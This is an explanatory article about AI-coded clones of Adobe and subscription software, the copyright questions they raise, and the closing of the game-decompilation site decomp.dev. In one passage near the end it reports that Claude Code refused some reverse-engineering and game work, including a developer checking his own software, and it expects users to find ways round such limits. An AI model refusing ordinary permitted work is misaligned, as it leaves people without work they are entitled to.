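In early October Brandon Thomas, chief executive of ArtCraft, announced free replacements for seven Adobe programs. PhotoCraft imitates Photoshop and FilmCraft imitates the video editor Premiere. The others replace Illustrator, Lightroom, After Effects, InDesign and Acrobat Pro. According to TechSpot's *Software is over*, Thomas built them in the programming language Rust with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. PHLEARN's *ArtCraft* (2026), published by a site that teaches Photoshop, reports that the Photoshop clone took two weeks.

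Thomas said Adobe's cancellation fees helped motivate the project. Subscribers who left certain annual plans early had to pay half of the remaining monthly payments. On a $60-a-month plan, someone who left after four months would owe $240. The US government sued Adobe in 2024 for allegedly hiding these fees. Adobe settled in March 2026 for $150 million, half of it in free services for customers, and denied wrongdoing. Tedium's *What ArtCraft’s Vibe-Coded Apps Say About Adobe* (2026) calls the project quixotic but says it raises important questions about what happens when companies ignore their users.

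The clones are under the MIT and Apache licences, so even Adobe could use the code in a closed product. The commenter who wanted commercial programs under the AGPL had asked for a stricter licence. Thomas might struggle to enforce even the requirement to keep the licence notices, because code that Claude wrote may have no copyright in the United States.

Thomas first promised "100% parity within a month", meaning that the clones would do everything Adobe's programs do. On Hacker News he said more cautiously that 99% would take months rather than years. InfoQ's *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones Says They Are “Not Anywhere Close”* (2026) reports that he also told readers there that the project was not anywhere close to ready. According to ArtCraft's own roadmap, the project was 45% ready for real work and needed another 2,300 to 4,100 hours of AI agents' time.

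Six agents working around the clock could get through 4,100 hours in about 29 days, so the first promise wasn't absurd by the project's own count. But that count covers only the agents' time, not the time people need to find what is missing or wrong. Some faults appear only when a professional uses the program on a real job.

Early testers found many such faults. *Software is over* (Downes, 2026) describes a test of LightCraft, the Lightroom clone. It couldn't import the RAW files from Downes's camera. RAW files hold unprocessed sensor data, and editing them is a large part of what photographers use Lightroom for. LightCraft let him edit the JPG versions instead, which he didn't consider a real substitute. Open-source libraries can already read many cameras' RAW files, so Adobe's secrecy probably wasn't the obstacle.

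Popular AI (2026), in *ArtCraft review*, tested the whole set and found it "not yet" good enough for most professionals. PhotoCraft could do real image editing, and VectorCraft seemed capable of ordinary drawing jobs. But speed was uneven, professional features were incomplete, and exchanging files with other programs was unreliable. Some tasks seemed to work until the testers went beyond a simple demonstration. Creative Bloq's *I tried those free AI-coded Adobe Creative Cloud clones* found that the programs were easy to install without an account and that none took up much more than 50 MB, while each Adobe program takes up several gigabytes.

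These tests date from the first two weeks, and the clones have probably improved since. Thomas offered to pay helpers and planned to cover some of the costs from ArtCraft's other business, which sells access to AI image and video models. The company has also released clones of Word, Excel and PowerPoint, and a program for technical drawing.

### The clean-room claim

Thomas calls the programs clean-room replacements and says he copied nothing copyrighted. TechSpot calls the method "AI-powered reverse engineering". Both could be accurate, since clean-room work starts with someone studying the original. The French article *« C'en est fini des logiciels »* reports that the clean-room claim is controversial. In a lawsuit, the judge would want to know whether Claude worked from manuals and screenshots or from Adobe's program files.

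Thomas has one advantage over Malus because Photoshop's current source code is secret. Claude probably wasn't trained on it, whereas a model that rewrites a popular open-source package was probably trained on the original.

The model may still have memorized code from other image editors. GIMP and Krita, two free alternatives to Photoshop, publish their code under the GPL, and Claude's training data probably includes both. PhotoCraft could therefore contain no Adobe code and still repeat passages that volunteers wrote for GIMP, without the credit or the copyleft terms. Comparing PhotoCraft's code with GIMP's and Krita's, function by function, would be a good way to check for this.

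The clones also look like Adobe's programs, and US courts have ruled differently on copying a program's appearance. In *Lotus v. Borland* (1995), an appeals court held that copyright didn't protect a spreadsheet's menu of commands, because the menu was a method of operating the program. In *Tetris v. Xio* (2012), a lower court found that a Tetris clone infringed by copying the look of the pieces and the playing field, although anyone may use the game's rules. PhotoCraft's menus are therefore probably safer from copyright claims than any icons or artwork that closely resemble Adobe's, but patents are a separate risk.

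In the first weeks, the press expected legal action. TechSpot doubted that Adobe would be pleased if the clones imitated its products too closely, and Creative Bloq assumed that lawyers at Adobe and Microsoft were already examining the clones.

### OccupySaaS and subscription services

A second project, OccupySaaS, targets software as a service (SaaS), which runs on the seller's computers and is used by customers over the internet, usually for a monthly fee. Tom's Hardware's *Disgruntled software developers start ambitious open-source revolt* describes the first two targets. ZeroAuthy is meant to replace Auth0, which handles logins for other companies' websites, and SalesCompel is meant to replace Salesforce, which keeps records of customers and sales.

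The sellers never distribute copies of these programs, so cloners can't take apart the program files. OccupySaaS's developers work from the public documentation, the APIs and the behaviour of the software development kits that Auth0 and Salesforce provide. Ayrey and Nolan describe nearly the same method on Malus's website.

As with Malus, incomplete documentation is a weakness. A manual can explain how to log a user in without explaining how the service detects the use of a stolen password, so a clone of Auth0 might let the thief in.

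Even a perfect copy of the code wouldn't replace the whole service. Someone still has to run the servers, protect the data and respond when logins fail at night. This makes the upkeep problem worse than it is for a cloned package, because a customer who leaves Salesforce for a clone has to run the system as well as repair it.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *I replaced a $120/year micro-SaaS in 20 minutes with LLM-generated code* describes how its writer took 20 minutes to replace a small service that cost $120 a year. The writer had been sceptical of predictions that language models would kill subscription software. Those predictions overlook reasons to subscribe other than that buying software is cheaper than building it. Workday, which sells software for managing staff, also keeps up with compliance requirements, and a one-time rewrite can't do that. A service that does one simple thing is therefore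 in much more danger than Workday.

### What a cloner can work from

Open-source projects give a cloner far more help than commercial products do:

| Target | What a cloner can study | How to check the clone |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source package | Source code, documentation, bug reports and often tests | Run the original's tests |
| Closed program on the customer's computer, such as Photoshop | Manuals, the running program and its compiled files | Open the same files in both and compare the results |
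| Online service, such as Salesforce | Documentation, programmers' kits and the service's replies | Send both the same requests and compare the replies |

Tests matter most in cloning software, as the ScanCode port showed. Adobe doesn't publish its tests, so anyone cloning Photoshop has to work out what to test as well as how to build the program. Open-source projects with careful documentation and tests are therefore the easiest to clone.

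But there is more to gain from cloning commercial software than open-source software. Replacing an MIT-licensed package only frees a company from including a short license notice, while replacing Adobe's programs can save a customer hundreds of dollars a year. As AI agents get better at working without the original's tests, commercial products are likely to become the more attractive target.

### Moody's argument

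Glyn Moody, who writes for Walled Culture, a site critical of copyright, thinks commercial software has already lost its legal protection. In *As predicted, it’s happening* (4 November), he recalls predicting in March, after the chardet rewrite, that people would use AI clean rooms to make new versions of any proprietary program. He cites Bruce Perens's view that AI lets anyone relicense open-source code, and argues that ArtCraft extends this to closed code. He accepts that the clones are only partial, but argues that the copyright in leading programs is "moot" because AI can reproduce some, and possibly most, of what they do.

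That goes too far, because copyright still forbids selling pirated copies of Photoshop or using Adobe's code and artwork in other programs. But it never gave Adobe a monopoly on editing photographs. Rivals didn't copy every feature mostly because the code was expensive to write, and Moody is right that AI has cut this cost enormously. Companies that sell online services depend on copyright even less, because their customers never receive a copy of the program.

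Moody also points to REA, short for Reverse Engineer Anything, a tool that lets an AI agent investigate how a feature of an existing program works and then build a version for the user's own product. REA doesn't need the source code, but it can inspect compiled programs, which copyright also covers. If the same agent studies the compiled program and writes the new one, there is no clean room. Connectix won against Sony without a strict clean room, but its finished product contained none of Sony's code. A developer using REA would be wise to make sure the new program contains none of the original's code.

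AI companies could make cloning harder by refusing to help with it. Walled Culture quotes a report that Claude Code, with Opus 5.5, had begun to refuse some work on games and reverse engineering. Jarred Walton was checking software he was developing himself on 31 October when he found that the model wouldn't continue, though an older one, Opus 4.8, would. Moody expects other AI companies to add similar limits, and users to find ways around them or switch to Chinese models they can download and run themselves. Walton's experience suggests that such limits will also hinder people who aren't cloning anything.

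### Who gains

Adobe's customers are the most obvious beneficiaries, if the clones become good enough to use. Even people who stay with Adobe might get better terms if it had to compete with a free copy. AI companies also gain, since whoever makes a clone pays to use a model. ArtCraft gets publicity for its own AI business.

Existing open-source projects could lose users and potential contributors to these clones. Someone who wants a free image editor and dislikes Adobe might have tried GIMP or Krita, reported a bug and perhaps stayed to help. If that person chooses PhotoCraft instead, the volunteers lose a user even though no one has broken or bypassed their licence.

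Some people who sell software expect to lose business too. Nolan told 404 Media in October that engineers kept telling him software as a service was "dying as a business model". Blanchard had said in the spring that much of the business of selling software was in danger, and that he didn't love this. These are forecasts by people who know the technology well, but early tests of ArtCraft give little reason to think Adobe has lost many professional customers yet.

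Small game developers already describe losses from copying. 404 Media interviewed Holmér, a developer whose game was copied within days of a post about it. Holmér said this discouraged posting about work in progress, for fear that someone would "finish it for you", make money from it and "steal the whole concept". Holmér added that copying a game used to take skill and effort. Lucas Pope, who made the game Papers, Please, has expressed a similar worry.

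Copyright gives game developers limited help because it protects a game's art and code but not its concept. Adobe also sells closed software, but it has lawyers, a brand and customers with years of files in its formats. A developer working alone on an unreleased game has little except the idea and a head start, so a fast clone could do more harm to that developer than to Adobe.

### The closing of decomp.dev

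AI has had a different effect on volunteers who decompile old video games. A game normally reaches players as machine code, which a processor can run but people can barely read. The volunteers study this code and write readable source code that does the same thing. Players can then run the game on new machines or change it, speedrunners can look for glitches that save time, and archivists can recover code that might otherwise be lost.

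The website decomp.dev, created in 2024, tracked projects that used an especially strict method called matching decompilation. The new source code has to compile to "the same exact binary as the original", according to the site's explanation, which the forum user bluesheep quoted. This usually requires the same compiler that the game's developers used. According to the site, communities formed around the work because it was complex and slow.

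The strict goal also suits AI agents well, because nobody has to judge whether the answer is correct. An agent can write a function, compile it, compare every byte with the original and try again until they match.

On 15 October 2026 the site's creator, who goes by Encounter, announced that it was closing. According to *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026), Encounter wrote that decompiling a moderately sized game used to take several active contributors years. Recent models such as GPT-6 Astra are much better at following complex directions and writing natural code, so a person who guides them and reviews the results can now work far faster. Encounter didn't object to that, but wrote that "the community aspect of decompilation has been broken".

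Encounter's main complaint was about "hostile forks", in which people copied unfinished decompilations, had AI "finish" them, and contributed little or nothing to the original projects. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) quotes Encounter explaining that some projects avoid AI for legal or ethical reasons. Others use it but don't want contributions from people who haven't checked whether the code is any good.

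Others raced to release a PC version of a game while volunteers were still decompiling it. Some used static recompilation, which translates the game's machine code to run on another computer without making the code readable. According to Encounter, the result works at a basic level but doesn't let people add features. The makers often call it a decompilation anyway, and a player who only wants the game on a PC may not care about the difference. For Encounter, the main purpose had always been research, because the volunteers love these games and want to understand how they work.

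The site had turned the work into a game by showing how much of each project was complete. This was motivating "when every fraction of a percent took real human effort", but with AI, Encounter wrote, it became "a hollow numbers game" for people who wanted to "burn tokens to make number go up". A volunteer might spend a weekend on one difficult function and raise the completion figure by a tenth of a percent, while somebody with an AI subscription may finish the rest of the project that same weekend.

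The volunteers can therefore lose their reason to take part even though the code stays free and more of it exists than before. Much of their reward came from solving a hard problem with other people and learning how a favourite game worked. The economic model of Koren and colleagues describes a different loss, in which users stop contacting a developer and the developer earns less. Paying decompilers for each user wouldn't replace the reward of solving the problem.

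This also differs from the fears about Malus, because the people making hostile forks don't need to escape a licence. The volunteers don't have a strong legal case of their own either. Code written to reproduce a game's exact machine code is close to a translation of it, and a court could well call it a derivative work. VGC is too confident in calling decompilation technically legal because the projects use no leaked material or copyrighted assets and players must supply their own copy of the game.

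The dispute is more like the one at Asahi Linux, whose developers say people took unfinished features from their personal copies of the code. Holmér described the same fear that someone else would finish the work. Developers can protect themselves by keeping a project private until it's done, but then nobody can help them, and newcomers can't learn by watching.

The extent of the damage is less clear. Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index* describes the closure as the end of a public index, and individual projects can continue without one. VGC reports that the community is divided and that some members welcome AI because it makes the work much quicker. But *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* (McClure, 2026) reports that some decompilation communities have given up altogether.

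Maintainers of ordinary packages may be less exposed. A matching decompilation has a fixed end, and the challenge is gone once somebody reaches it. A package such as chardet is never finished, because new bugs and uses keep appearing and somebody has to decide what to do about them. Maintainers who enjoy those decisions still have work to do after an AI has written the code, but those who mainly enjoyed writing it may feel much as the decompilers do.
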